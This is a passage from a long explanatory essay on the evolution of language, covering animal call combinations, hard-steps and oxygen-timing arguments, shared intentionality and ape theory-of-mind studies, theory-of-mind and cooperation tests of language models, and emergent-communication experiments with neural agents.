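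In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) have since seriously challenged the statistics. They note that each of the 19 combinations occurred only 5 to 18 times, in 3 to 12 animals. They also applied the original method to 10,000 random datasets in which calls had no connection with circumstances. They would have expected about 5 per cent of these to show a significant relationship, but 34.5 per cent showed at least one. When they kept the gaps in the real data and randomised the rest, the figure rose to 84.3 per cent. Some of the excess could arise because they counted a dataset if any one of several comparisons was significant, but that would not explain why the gaps made such a difference.

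Wartel and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the real calls 10,000 times and rebuilt the map each time. In 26 per cent of the shuffles, the call types were at least as well separated as in the real data. This casts doubt on the meanings of the single calls as well as the combinations. Bonobos presumably don't use all their calls interchangeably, so the test may need more data to detect the differences. The result leaves compositionality in bonobos unproven but does not rule it out.

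Better statistics alone would not settle the matter. Klinedinst (2025) explains in *Compositionality in human and animal communication* that the best evidence for a rule is that someone understands a combination they have never encountered. A person who knows "bad dancer" and "mopper" understands "bad mopper" at once. The bonobo study found no general rule linking the combinations, so bonobos could have learned each one as a unit. Thom Scott-Phillips, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that even bacteria, which signal with combinations of molecules, seem to meet most of the study's criteria.

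Researchers have tried something like the "bad mopper" test on Japanese tits, which mob a predator when they hear an alert call followed by a call that summons other birds. When the researchers replaced the second call with the equivalent call of another species, the willow tit, the Japanese tits still responded. If they had learned the foreign call by living alongside willow tits, they must have applied a rule to a new combination.

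But Klinedinst points out that European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of black-capped chickadees, which they never meet, so such responses may not need learning. Testing Japanese tits that have never lived near willow tits would help show whether their response is learned. Another possibility is that the birds hear two separate messages, "danger" and "come here", and react sensibly to both.

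Similar doubts apply to other species. Southern pied babblers, an African bird species, also combine an alert call with a call for company. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* reports that listeners approach faster when they hear both calls than when they hear only the call for company. *Compositionality in animals and humans* describes how male Campbell's monkeys call "krak" for leopards but "krak-oo" for a wide range of disturbances. Researchers have debated for more than a decade whether such monkey calls are compositional, and *Overlooked evidence for semantic compositionality and signal reduction in wild chimpanzees* concludes that there is no firm answer.

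Whales make elaborate sounds with no known meanings. Sperm whales exchange short sequences of clicks called codas. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, found that the whales vary features of their codas depending on the conversation and imitate each other's variations. Others have found that codas also differ in ways that resemble the differences between human vowels. But *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (2025) stresses that nobody has shown that any coda refers to anything. Signals built from a stock of parts are combinatorial, but they aren't compositional without meanings.

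Humpback whales come closer to the cultural side of language. Their songs change in the same direction over several years, and the males of a population keep up with the changes. *When does cultural evolution become cumulative culture?* treats the growing complexity of songs as a kind of ratchet, but finds it unclear whether the changes are improvements, because nobody has linked particular songs to breeding success. Mercado (2021), in *Song Morphing by Humpback Whales*, doubts that copying explains the changes, because populations that cannot hear each other alter their songs in similar ways and old patterns return after years. The whales may instead be following shared inborn tendencies.

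Some animal songs share statistical patterns with language. In human texts, a few words are very common and most are rare, roughly following Zipf's law. Youngblood (2024), in *Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song*, found the same pattern in a songbird, along with a tendency for common syllables to be short. But such patterns don't require meaning. *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* describes an experiment in which people played a memory game with meaningless sequences, which passed from one player to the next. The sequences developed a distribution very similar to that of words.

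Apes have done best at language when people taught them. Lana, a chimpanzee, learned to understand and produce messages made of several symbols. Kanzi, a bonobo, used word order to tell "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil", but he seems to have struggled with phrases inside other phrases. These apes learned from people who already had a language and worked hard to teach it. Their success shows that an ape's brain can handle some of what language requires, but it doesn't show that apes were about to invent language themselves.

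### Parts that evolved repeatedly and parts that did not

The evidence differs greatly from one ability to another:

| Ability | Other species | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new sounds | Some birds, bats, seals, elephants and whales | Strong |
| Referring to a particular danger or place | Several monkeys and birds; honeybees | Strong |
| Using two calls together in a fixed order | Tits, babblers and some primates | Good |
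| Changing a shared song over generations | Songbirds, probably humpback whales | Good for birds, disputed for whales |
| Combining meanings by a general rule | Apes taught by people, perhaps tits | Disputed in the wild |
| Placing combinations inside others without limit | None known | No evidence |

The abilities near the top evolved in lineages that are only distantly related, so they are very unlikely to be hard steps, at least for animals with nervous systems like theirs. Shulman and Bostrom draw the same conclusion about intelligence in general. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet both lineages evolved good memories and tool use. Each ability that turns out to be easy to evolve leaves one fewer way that language could have been hard to evolve.

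Shulman and Bostrom illustrate a weakness in this reasoning with chess programs, which outplay people but use methods that programmers can't easily adapt to other tasks. Similarly, a bird's method of joining two calls might not be able to evolve into a way of forming sentences.

Language could also be rare even if the abilities it needs are common. Suppose it needs four abilities and each exists in one in 20 large-brained lineages. If they evolve independently, only one lineage in 160,000 will have all four. They are probably connected, though, since living in groups favours several of them, and that would make the combination much less rare. But we can't tell how often all four occur together from a list of species that each have one or two.

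### Oxygen and the timing of language

If language and the other proposed hard steps were not improbable, something else must explain why they took so long. Carter dismissed this possibility in 1983 because he found it hard to think of another reason for the delay. Mills and colleagues suggest that each step had to wait until Earth's environment allowed it, and then followed fairly predictably.

Their main example is oxygen. The air had almost none until about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago, about halfway through Earth's history. It reached roughly today's level only 420 to 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level, and open fires need about 88 per cent. So people could have lived on Earth only during the last 9 per cent of its history.

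This works fairly well for animals. They need much less oxygen than we do, perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the present level, but even that was missing for the first half of Earth's history. According to some estimates, oxygen stayed around or below this minimum until about the time animals appeared, but according to others there was enough hundreds of millions of years earlier, so it is unclear whether oxygen determined exactly when they appeared.

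Changing the length of the window also changes what Carter's model implies. If humans could have evolved at any time from 400 million years ago until a billion years from now, we arrived 29 per cent of the way through. If that window contained one hard step, humans would evolve this early in 29 per cent of the histories in which they evolve. The figure falls to 8 per cent with two hard steps and about 2 per cent with three. With this window, our date no longer suggests a long series of hard steps since the rise of oxygen, although it remains compatible with a single hard step.

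Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the changes in the environment to be likely. They think oxygen was probably bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had evolved, but if its rise needed luck, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. Telescopes may eventually help test their alternative, which predicts that oxygen-rich air is common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. We would learn little about language from such a finding, because language doesn't change the air.

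Oxygen also explains the timing of language much less well than the timing of animals, because language appeared about 400 million years after there was enough oxygen. Drier climates and more changeable habitats may have pushed some of our ancestors towards new ways of living, but similar changes had happened many times before.

A more likely cause of the delay is that large brains took a long time to evolve. Early primates, whales and elephants all had small brains for their size, and most of the large increases came within the last 40 million years. These increases could have happened without any trend towards intelligence. If brain size changes at random in each lineage, the largest brains will tend to get larger over time, because there is a limit to how small a brain can be. The slow evolution of large brains would explain why language did not appear 100 million years ago, but not why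 only our lineage acquired it when several others also evolved large brains.

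## Shared intentionality and theory of mind as the harder step behind language

Dolphins, elephants and apes have had large brains for millions of years without developing language, so something besides brain size probably set our ancestors apart. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who has spent decades comparing apes with children, thinks it was a way of cooperating in which people form joint goals and attend to things together, each knowing that the other is doing so. He calls the skill and motive for this "shared intentionality" and argues that language grew out of it. If he is right, the hard part of language was social and came before words or grammar.

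Shared intentionality is related to theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and know, but one can occur without the other. A poker player, for example, works out what the other players believe in order to beat them.

### Pointing before words

A man in a bar waits until the bartender looks at him, then points to his empty glass, and the bartender fills it. Pointing only indicates a direction. The bartender has to work out that the man means the emptiness of the glass and wants another drink, which is easy because both know what people do in bars. Tomasello (2021), in *Communicating Without Conventions*, uses such cases to argue that people can communicate a great deal without agreed signals. They can also mime things that are out of sight, as when a worker on a noisy building site pretends to use a chainsaw so that a colleague will bring one.

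Infants point to make requests and share information before they can talk. One child aged eleven and a half months pointed to a glass a few minutes after the mother had poured water into it, to ask for more. Another, at thirteen and a half months, saw the mother looking for a fridge magnet and pointed to the fruit basket where it was hidden. Hearing language all their lives might have helped these infants, but deaf children of hearing parents, who meet almost no usable language in their first year, start pointing at about the same age.

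Tomasello concludes that pointing and mime came first in evolution too. A group can turn a gesture into a fixed sign only if its members already understand the gesture without a convention. Grammar would have come later, as people wanted to say more. *Origins of Human Communication*, a summary of Tomasello's book by the research centre CARTA, explains that asking for help with something in view takes very little grammar, while informing people and sharing attitudes take much more.

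This solves much of the start-up problem. The first person to mime a chainsaw can be understood by someone who has never seen the sign, as long as that person assumes the mime is meant to tell them something.

### Meaning by inference

Tomasello borrows from the philosopher Paul Grice and from relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson set out in 1986. Sperber and Wilson argued that human communication relies mainly on inference, whereas in a pure code, such as Morse, the receiver looks up what each signal stands for. The speaker gives the hearer some evidence and makes clear that it is intended for them, and the hearer infers what the speaker must have meant for it to be worth their attention. If someone offers you another drink and you answer that you have an early train, the host understands at once that you mean "no", though no dictionary gives your words that meaning.

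Making the intention evident is essential. A guest who leaves an empty glass where the host will notice it may get a refill without asking for one. If the guest catches the host's eye and raises the glass, that is asking, because the guest wants the host to recognise it as a request.

The cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips turned this into a claim about evolution. On his view, other animals can communicate because of learned or inherited associations, which inference may supplement. Humans can communicate because of inference, and language, a shared code, makes that communication vastly more expressive. Adding calls to an ape's repertoire would then never produce a language, because the calls would still depend on associations.

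The account seems to require speakers and hearers to handle several nested mental states, since the speaker intends the hearer to recognise that the speaker intends the hearer to believe something. One-year-olds communicate by pointing, but most children fail the standard spoken test of understanding false beliefs until they are about four. So either pointing takes less theory of mind than the account implies, or small children understand more about other minds than the standard test shows.

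### Why honest signals are hard to start

Both accounts assume that people want to inform each other, and natural selection doesn't easily produce that wish. Suppose one forager tells another where to find food. Acting on a true report gains the listener a benefit *b*, and acting on a false one costs *c*. If a share *q* of reports is true, listening pays only when

*q* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a good find does three times as much good as a wasted walk does harm, it is worth acting on reports when more than a quarter of them are true. If the report is that a river is safe to cross, and a false report does twenty times as much harm as a true one does good, more than 95 per cent of reports have to be true.

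Speakers have different interests. Telling the truth about food means sharing it, and a false report can send a rival the wrong way. If liars and people who keep quiet do better than honest speakers, the share of true reports falls until listeners are better off ignoring everyone and speaking becomes pointless.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that signals can stay honest if they take a lot of resources to produce, as a weak peacock can't grow an enormous tail. This doesn't explain why words would stay honest, because lying takes no more effort than telling the truth. Shared interests are a better safeguard. Worker bees in a hive are mostly sisters and gain nothing by misdirecting each other. Repeated dealings also help, since people stop listening to a known liar. In 2010 Sperber and several colleagues added that listeners protect themselves through "epistemic vigilance", judging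 who is reliable and checking claims against what they already know.

Tomasello's answer is that our ancestors came to depend on each other for food, so a hunter who misinformed a partner would go hungry too. Planer's *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality* examines a version of the theory that Tomasello developed with Ivan Gonzalez-Cabrera. This version gives weight to both foraging together and cooperative breeding, in which adults other than the parents help raise the young. Either would favor honest communication, at least within the group. But showing that cooperation came before language is much harder than explaining why cooperation would have made language useful.

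### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If shared intentionality distinguishes us from other apes, small children should already outdo apes at social tasks but be no better at others. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. All of them took the same 16 tasks. Ten concerned the physical world, such as following a reward as its hiding place moved or choosing the right tool. The other six covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what another individual sees or is trying to do.

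| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, correct | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks, correct | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Chimpanzees beat the children at adding up quantities and at using a stick to fetch a reward. Herrmann and colleagues take this as evidence that children have special skills for absorbing a culture, rather than just more general intelligence.

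However, the children had been using language for about a year, so their social advantage might be partly a result of language. This makes the experiment weaker evidence than infants' pointing about what came before language.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to the whole method. They examined nine well-known comparisons of apes and children, including that of Herrmann and colleagues, and found that the two groups always differed in more than species. The apes took the tests in cages. Most had grown up in institutions, without the daily pointing, showing and giving that surrounds a human child. Researchers recruited the children mainly through advertisements, but took whichever apes were available. The ages rarely matched either. Herrmann and colleagues, for example, compared toddlers with apes aged 3 to 21.

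Changing one test condition can change a result. One experiment found that infants would point to a toy out of reach, while apes always walked up to the food before they gestured. But the infants were less than 2 metres from the toys, and the apes were 6 metres from the food. When Leavens and colleagues offered 166 chimpanzees food at distances like the infants', about half signalled from where they were, as the infants had. Tomasello (2022) replies in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* that the count included begging, banging on the cage and spitting, none of which refers to anything.

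*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that monkeys did about as well as apes on the same tests, though their brains are much smaller. This is another reason to doubt that the tests measure the kind of intelligence that large brains are for.

### Whether apes understand helpful pointing

The most disputed evidence comes from a game described in Tomasello's *Why Don't Apes Point?* (2006). One person hides food in one of three containers, and a second person, who has already shown the ape that they are there to help, points to the right one. Apes chose at random, although they are good at following where someone is looking. Two-year-olds did very well, and later work found that 14-month-olds already understand the gesture.

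In one variation, a person competed with the ape for the food and reached unsuccessfully for the right container. The reach looked much like pointing, but this time the apes chose correctly. *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks* (Hare and Tomasello, 2004) reports the same advantage for competition across four experiments. Tomasello thinks apes easily infer that someone wants what is in the container, but don't infer that someone wants them to know what is in it, perhaps because they rarely meet anyone who does.

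Some evidence conflicts with this. MacLean and Hare (2014) found that bonobos and chimpanzees did better with a helpful gesture than with one that showed which object to avoid. Leavens found that two apes in the original pointing study that had grown up among people did about as well as the children. *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?* notes that Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to follow spoken English, carried out requests such as putting the telephone on the television. It would be strange if he could tell what words referred to but could not understand pointing.

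The clearest challenge comes from an experiment in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* (2026). Melis, Rossano and colleagues suspected that a chimpanzee looking for food pays no attention to helpful people. They put the tools for reaching some grapes in one of two boxes, 1.5 metres apart, and gave each of nine sanctuary chimpanzees a key that would open only one box. An experimenter crouched midway between the boxes and pointed at one of them across the body, so that the finger came no closer to it than necessary.

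| What the experimenter did | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Pointed and looked, called the chimpanzee's name and made food grunts | 73% |
| Pointed and looked | 53% |
| Looked and made food grunts | 46% |

With the name and grunts added, the chimpanzees' score fell between those of human infants at 14 months (64 per cent) and 18 months (77 per cent) in a similar game. The chimpanzees would have scored 50 per cent by guessing. They didn't improve over the trials, so they probably hadn't learned the skill during the test.

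The experiment tested only nine chimpanzees, and it can't show why combining a food grunt with pointing worked. A chimpanzee might hear the grunt, follow the line of the arm and find the right box without understanding that the person means to help. Still, the result weakens the old claim that chimpanzees can't use a helpful point. They can when something makes them attend to it, and their failure without the grunt looks more like lack of interest than lack of ability.

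Tomasello's larger claim also rests on what apes do of their own accord. Twelve-month-old infants who saw an adult return to some papers and look around for a stapler often pointed to where it had gone, though they had no use for it themselves. In 2006 Tomasello wrote that nobody had reliably seen one ape point for another. By 2022 there were a few candidates, including four observations of young wild chimpanzees reaching towards something they couldn't get, three of them from one mother and child on a single occasion. Some chimpanzees also scratch themselves in an exaggerated way to show a partner where to groom. These gestures are requests, and nobody has found an ape that points at something merely to share an interest in it.

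Another experiment that Tomasello describes tested joint goals. Pairs of chimpanzees were eating raisins when bananas appeared some metres away. They could get the bananas only by working together, and they lost the raisins if they left them. Usually one set off and the other followed. They succeeded less often when a barrier hid them from each other, yet they never called or gestured before setting off, whereas children in the same situation often did.

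### What apes know about other minds

An ape that doesn't volunteer information might still know who lacks it, but early tests suggested otherwise. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) describe a nonverbal test from 1999 in which five-year-olds readily took account of another person's false belief and chimpanzees did not. Apes tend to do badly when they have to cooperate, so Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *A competitive nonverbal false belief task for children and apes*, had both groups compete with a person who held a false belief about where a reward was. The children chose correctly, but the apes still failed.

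In 2016 an eye-tracking study by Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues gave a different result. They showed apes films in which someone in a King Kong costume hid a stolen stone in one of two boxes, then took it away while its owner was out of sight. When the owner came back to search, 17 of the 22 apes that looked at either box looked first at the one where the owner wrongly believed the stone was. In another film King Kong hid in one of two haystacks, and 20 of 30 apes looked first at the one where the person searching for him wrongly believed he was, which could well be chance.

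An ape might do this without any idea of belief, by following a rule such as "people search where they last saw a thing". Kano and colleagues tried to rule this out in 2019. Some apes learned that a barrier was see-through from close up, and others that an identical-looking barrier was opaque. Then they watched a film in which a person stood behind such a barrier while an object disappeared. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque tended to expect the person to search in the old place. Since all the apes watched the same film, a rule about visible behaviour can't easily explain the difference. However, where an ape looks is weaker evidence than what it chooses, and similar eye-tracking tests with young children have often failed to replicate.

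Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, asked whether apes act on what they know about someone else's ignorance. Three male bonobos, including Kanzi, watched an experimenter put food under one of three cups. A second person had to find the food, and the bonobo could then eat it. A screen stood between that person and the cups during the hiding, and in half of each bonobo's 48 trials it had a window. The person then looked over the cups for ten seconds, wondering aloud where the food was.

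The odds that a bonobo would point were about three and a half times as high when the person hadn't seen the food hidden, and the bonobos also pointed sooner. One bonobo, Nyota, took a further test and pointed much less when nobody was there to see. Townrow and Krupenye connect these findings with an earlier field study in which wild chimpanzees gave more alarm calls about a snake when their companions hadn't noticed it.

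Two letters disputed what the experiment showed. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, argues that ordinary learning is enough to explain the result. The practice trials had taught the bonobos that food arrives without pointing when the person can see the cups. When the screen was solid, a bonobo that didn't point got the food in only a third of trials, so pointing improved its chances. In Tauzin's own experiments, which used new situations and more animals, both apes and infants could adjust their pointing, but only infants adjusted it to what their partner knew.

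Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, imagine being chained up in a dungeon with the key outside the window. You would point out the key to a passing stranger without any idea of what the stranger knew. Likewise, the bonobos might recognise when someone knows where the food is without having any view about what anyone else knows. As evidence that the bonobos understand ignorance, Royka and Santos want to see that they expect something of an ignorant person, for instance that the person will look for information or is unlikely to find the food on the first try among fifty hiding places.

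Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, accept that their experiment alone can't rule this out. They think their reading fits better with the false-belief studies. It probably does, but the conclusion then depends on eye movements again. The dispute matters less for the origin of language than it might seem, because on either reading apes can tell when they need to point. But they have little interest in pointing to help others, and in these experiments they were asking for their own food.

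### How improbable a change of motive would be

If apes already have much of the skill, fewer evolutionary changes were needed than Tomasello's early work suggested. Motives vary in strength, and selection can strengthen them gradually wherever partners depend on each other. Cooperative breeding has evolved many times, in marmosets, meerkats and many birds. Pet dogs usually do better than apes at following a human point, although people have kept dogs for a few tens of thousands of years at most. Leavens and colleagues warn that at least one study compared self-selected pets with apes from a zoo and a sanctuary. But if part of the dogs' advantage is inherited, sensitivity to helpful signals can evolve quickly in animals that live alongside a species that gives them.

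That last condition is the hard one to meet. Dogs had people to respond to, but our first helpful ancestors had only each other. No other living ape raises its young cooperatively, so the combination of an ape's brain and a way of life that rewards honesty may be rare. Each exists without the other, and nobody yet knows how rare the combination is.

### Theory-of-mind tests for language models

A common test for children uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child says where Sally will look for it. To test a language model, researchers write out such a story and ask the model to answer a question or finish a sentence. In one of the psychologist Michal Kosinski's stories, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate," and the model has to work out what someone who has read only the label believes is inside.

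Kosinski reported in early 2023 that language models had begun to pass false-belief tests. The version published in 2024 used 40 such tasks. Each task combined a false-belief story with matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and with reversed versions, for eight stories in all. A model solved a task only if it got all eight right. Models from before 2022 solved none of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent, and its successor GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children.

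Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, had meanwhile made small changes to the stories. In one, the bag labelled "chocolate" is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn inside. GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate". It made similar mistakes when the character couldn't read or had filled the bag themselves. The classic tests appear in many books and papers, so a model could do well on them by recognising the pattern.

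In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests, covering false beliefs, irony, hints, misleading remarks and social blunders. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on most of them, but it was bad at recognising a faux pas, such as criticising someone's curtains without knowing that they had just bought them. Further questions showed that GPT-4 had usually identified the likely explanation but tended not to commit to it. Also in 2024, Winnie Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched adults at following chains of belief up to six levels deep, such as "she thinks that he knows that they want…".

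By 2024 written tests were becoming less able to distinguish models from people, and Ullman's examples are now of historical interest, but models still had a subtler weakness. SimpleToM, a set of short stories that Yuling Gu and colleagues published late that year, includes one in which a shopper picks up a closed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy inside. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, nearly always answered correctly that the shopper was unaware of the mould. Asked whether the shopper would pay for the crisps or report them, it was right only 49.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 93.5 per cent when the researchers both reminded it of its answer about what the shopper knew and told it to reason step by step about the shopper's state of mind.

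### Tests with a partner

In a story test, the model observes the characters but doesn't interact with them. In 2025 Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued that such tests measure the wrong thing, and distinguished predicting what others will do from adapting to them. They found that models that predicted well could still adapt poorly, even to an opponent who always played rock in rock, paper, scissors.

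Elif Akata and colleagues reported something similar that year. They had models play repeated games, including one in which two players prefer different outcomes but would both rather match than not. People often settle this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option even when its partner was plainly alternating, though it could predict the partner's next move when asked. When the researchers had it make that prediction before each move, it coordinated much better, including with human partners.

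Language models were already good at conversation. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human persona, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real person.

Early in 2026 Jared Moore and colleagues published a test that combines these abilities. A persuader must get someone to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing the right facts, and which facts are right depends on what that person already knows and cares about. When the researchers supplied that information, language models did very well against a computer program that drew only rational conclusions. When the models had to ask for it, they did worse than chance, while people did moderately well either way. But the models persuaded human targets better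 than people did in every condition. They seem to have done this by presenting arguments well rather than by finding out what information the listener lacked.

Cooperation proved harder in CooperBench, also from early 2026, which gave two coding agents different features to add to the same program and let them exchange messages. Pairs succeeded about 30 per cent less often than a single agent that did both jobs. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke commitments, and had wrong expectations about what their partners were doing. Tomasello's account of joint goals is largely about such commitments.

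Stronger models have since replaced the ones used in all these experiments, and results on the written tests give little reason to expect this kind of weakness to last. The order in which the abilities appeared is more informative than any single score. Models could describe other minds before they reliably acted on those descriptions. Infants develop these abilities in the opposite order, helping an adult find a stapler years before they can explain what Sally thinks in the Sally-Anne test.

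Chimpanzees did better when someone called their name before pointing, and models did better when asked to predict their partner's move, though neither prompt taught them anything new. Without these prompts, the tests measured whether the chimpanzees and models used an ability, but researchers had been tempted to read the results as showing whether they had it.

### Learning about minds from text

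If shared intentionality was the hard part of language, training on human text let language models avoid it. Novels, letters, court records and online arguments are full of people working out what others think, want and hide. To continue such a text well, a model has to keep track of who knows what. It can learn a good deal about beliefs and motives this way, without needing anything from others or having evolved among partners who might deceive it.

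Text mostly leaves out what partners don't need to write down. The man in the bar can get his drink by pointing because he and the bartender share a situation. Someone reading about it may learn that he pointed and got his drink, but doesn't have to work out what the pointing meant while the man waits. This would explain why acting with a partner was harder for the models than reading about partners. The gap need not be permanent, since developers also train models by having them act and rewarding success.

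The people who use a language model supply much of the rest of what communication requires. They read its output as if someone meant something by it, try to work out what, and ask again if they can't. Adults do the same for infants, but the first speakers' listeners had not yet evolved to do this.

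## Experiments in which artificial agents invent a language

Language models are poor evidence about how hard it was for language to begin, because they learn from text written by people who already had language. A closer test is to build agents with no language, give them a reason to communicate and see what develops. Researchers call this emergent communication. In most of these experiments, the agents are small neural networks that start with random parameters and are not trained on any text.

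### The signalling game

Most experiments use a version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A speaker sees an object and sends a message made of symbols that mean nothing yet. A listener receives the message and has to pick the same object, either from a few candidates or from every object in the game. If the listener is right, both players get a reward.

No rule fixes what a symbol should mean, so any code works if it gives every object its own message. The players can also get stuck with no code at all, which is a small version of the start-up problem. If the speaker sends random symbols, the listener loses nothing by ignoring them, and if the listener ignores them, the speaker gains nothing by choosing them carefully.

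Suppose there are four objects, and each message consists of two letters, which can be A or B:

| Object | Compositional code | Shuffled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AA | AA |
| Red square | AB | BB |
| Blue circle | BA | AB |
| Blue square | BB | BA |

In the compositional code, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape, so a listener who has learned the first three rows can work out the fourth. In the shuffled code, the first letter gives the shape, but the second means nothing by itself, since A goes with both the red circle and the blue square. A listener could work out the fourth row only by elimination, which doesn't help when there are thousands of objects.

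The usual measure of this difference is topographic similarity, which is high when similar objects have similar messages. For each pair of objects *i* and *j*, count the attributes on which they differ, *d*<sub>object</sub>, and the symbols on which their messages differ, *d*<sub>message</sub>. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation (ρ) between the two counts over all pairs:

topsim = ρ(*d*<sub>object</sub>(*i*, *j*), *d*<sub>message</sub>(*i*, *j*))

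In the compositional code, the two counts agree for all six pairs, so topographic similarity is 1. In the shuffled code, the red circle and the red square differ only in shape, but their messages differ in both letters, and topographic similarity is −0.5.

There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects. Eight of them are compositional, because either letter can stand for colour and each letter's two values can go either way round. The compositional share shrinks very quickly as the number of objects grows. With 64 objects made from three attributes of four values each, and messages of three symbols from an alphabet of four, about 10<sup>89</sup> codes work perfectly and only 82,944 of them are compositional. Agents that settled on a working code at random would practically never get a compositional one. But agents learn their code rather than picking it at random, so a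 compositional code may still be likely if something in the game or the learning favours it.

### Training on separate symbols

Training a neural network requires working out how small changes to its parameters would affect its error. Messages between agents interrupt this calculation because the speaker sends either A or B, with nothing in between, so a slight change in its parameters usually doesn't change what the listener receives.

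One solution is REINFORCE, a method that the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. The speaker's network gives each possible message *m* a probability π(*m* | *o*) for the object *o*, and the program draws a message at random with those probabilities. After the game, it changes the speaker's parameters θ by

Δθ = η (*R* − *b*) ∇ log π(*m* | *o*)

where *R* is the reward, *b* is the average recent reward, η is a small step size, and ∇ is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make that message more likely. A message that did better than average becomes more probable, and one that did worse becomes less probable.

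The rule follows from the goal of raising the expected reward, which is the sum over messages of π(*m* | *o*) *R*(*m*). Its gradient is the sum of ∇π(*m* | *o*) *R*(*m*). Because ∇π equals π ∇ log π, that sum is the average of *R* ∇ log π over the messages the speaker sends. The program can therefore estimate it by playing many games. Subtracting *b* from *R* leaves the average unchanged but makes the estimate less noisy.

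Suppose the speaker has one parameter and starts out sending A or B with equal probability for a red circle. It sends A, the listener happens to guess right, and the average reward so far is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the probability of A for a red circle rises from 50 to about 56 per cent. The listener's parameters also change, making it more likely to choose the red circle when it receives A. Such accidental successes reinforce each other, which is how agents usually get out of the state where the listener ignores the messages.

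The other common method, Gumbel-softmax, replaces the symbol with a blend during training. The program adds random noise *g*<sub>k</sub> to the logarithm of each symbol's probability π<sub>k</sub>, and gives symbol *k* the weight

*y*<sub>k</sub> = exp((log π<sub>k</sub> + *g*<sub>k</sub>)/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp((log π<sub>j</sub> + *g*<sub>j</sub>)/τ)

If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, the symbol with the largest weight is a fair draw from the original probabilities. The message is a blend of symbols, which might be 95 per cent A and 5 per cent B, and it approaches a single symbol as the temperature τ falls towards zero. Because the blend changes smoothly, the program can trace the listener's error back through the message and correct the speaker directly.

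Some experiments train the speaker with gradients passed back from the listener, and animals have nothing like this. REINFORCE is closer to nature, because it updates the speaker's parameters using only what the speaker sent and how well that worked.

### Codes that work but look little like language

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) ran an early and influential experiment with neural agents, described in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*. Two agents, a speaker and a listener, saw the same two photographs, drawn from 463 kinds of object such as cats, apples and cars. The speaker knew which photograph was the target and sent the listener one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. After training, the listener picked the target 99 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

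Speakers with a general-purpose network used only two symbols, even when 100 were available. Two are enough when a message only has to separate two pictures. The two symbols roughly matched the distinction between living and non-living things. Speakers with a network built to compare the pictures feature by feature used up to 58 symbols. These matched human categories such as "mammal" or "weapon" better, though still far from perfectly.

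These agents also had some help from people, because they received the photographs through a vision network already trained on pictures that people had sorted into named categories. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, later removed this help by training the whole system from random parameters. The agents could still communicate, even about kinds of object that did not appear in training.

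*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested whether agents that succeed at a task develop compositional codes. One agent saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values. The other had to identify two of these attributes by asking two one-symbol questions. The agents trained on 80 per cent of the 64 objects and were then tested on the rest.

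| Conditions | Both attributes right, training objects | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 symbols for each agent | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 symbols for questions, 12 for answers | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 symbols for questions, 4 for answers, and the answering agent forgets the first question | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. With 12 symbols, the second answer made sense only together with the first. Only the strictest conditions produced a code that people could read, in which one question symbol meant "colour?" and a certain reply to it always meant blue. The agents did equally well in training under all three conditions, so the reward gave them no reason to prefer the readable code.

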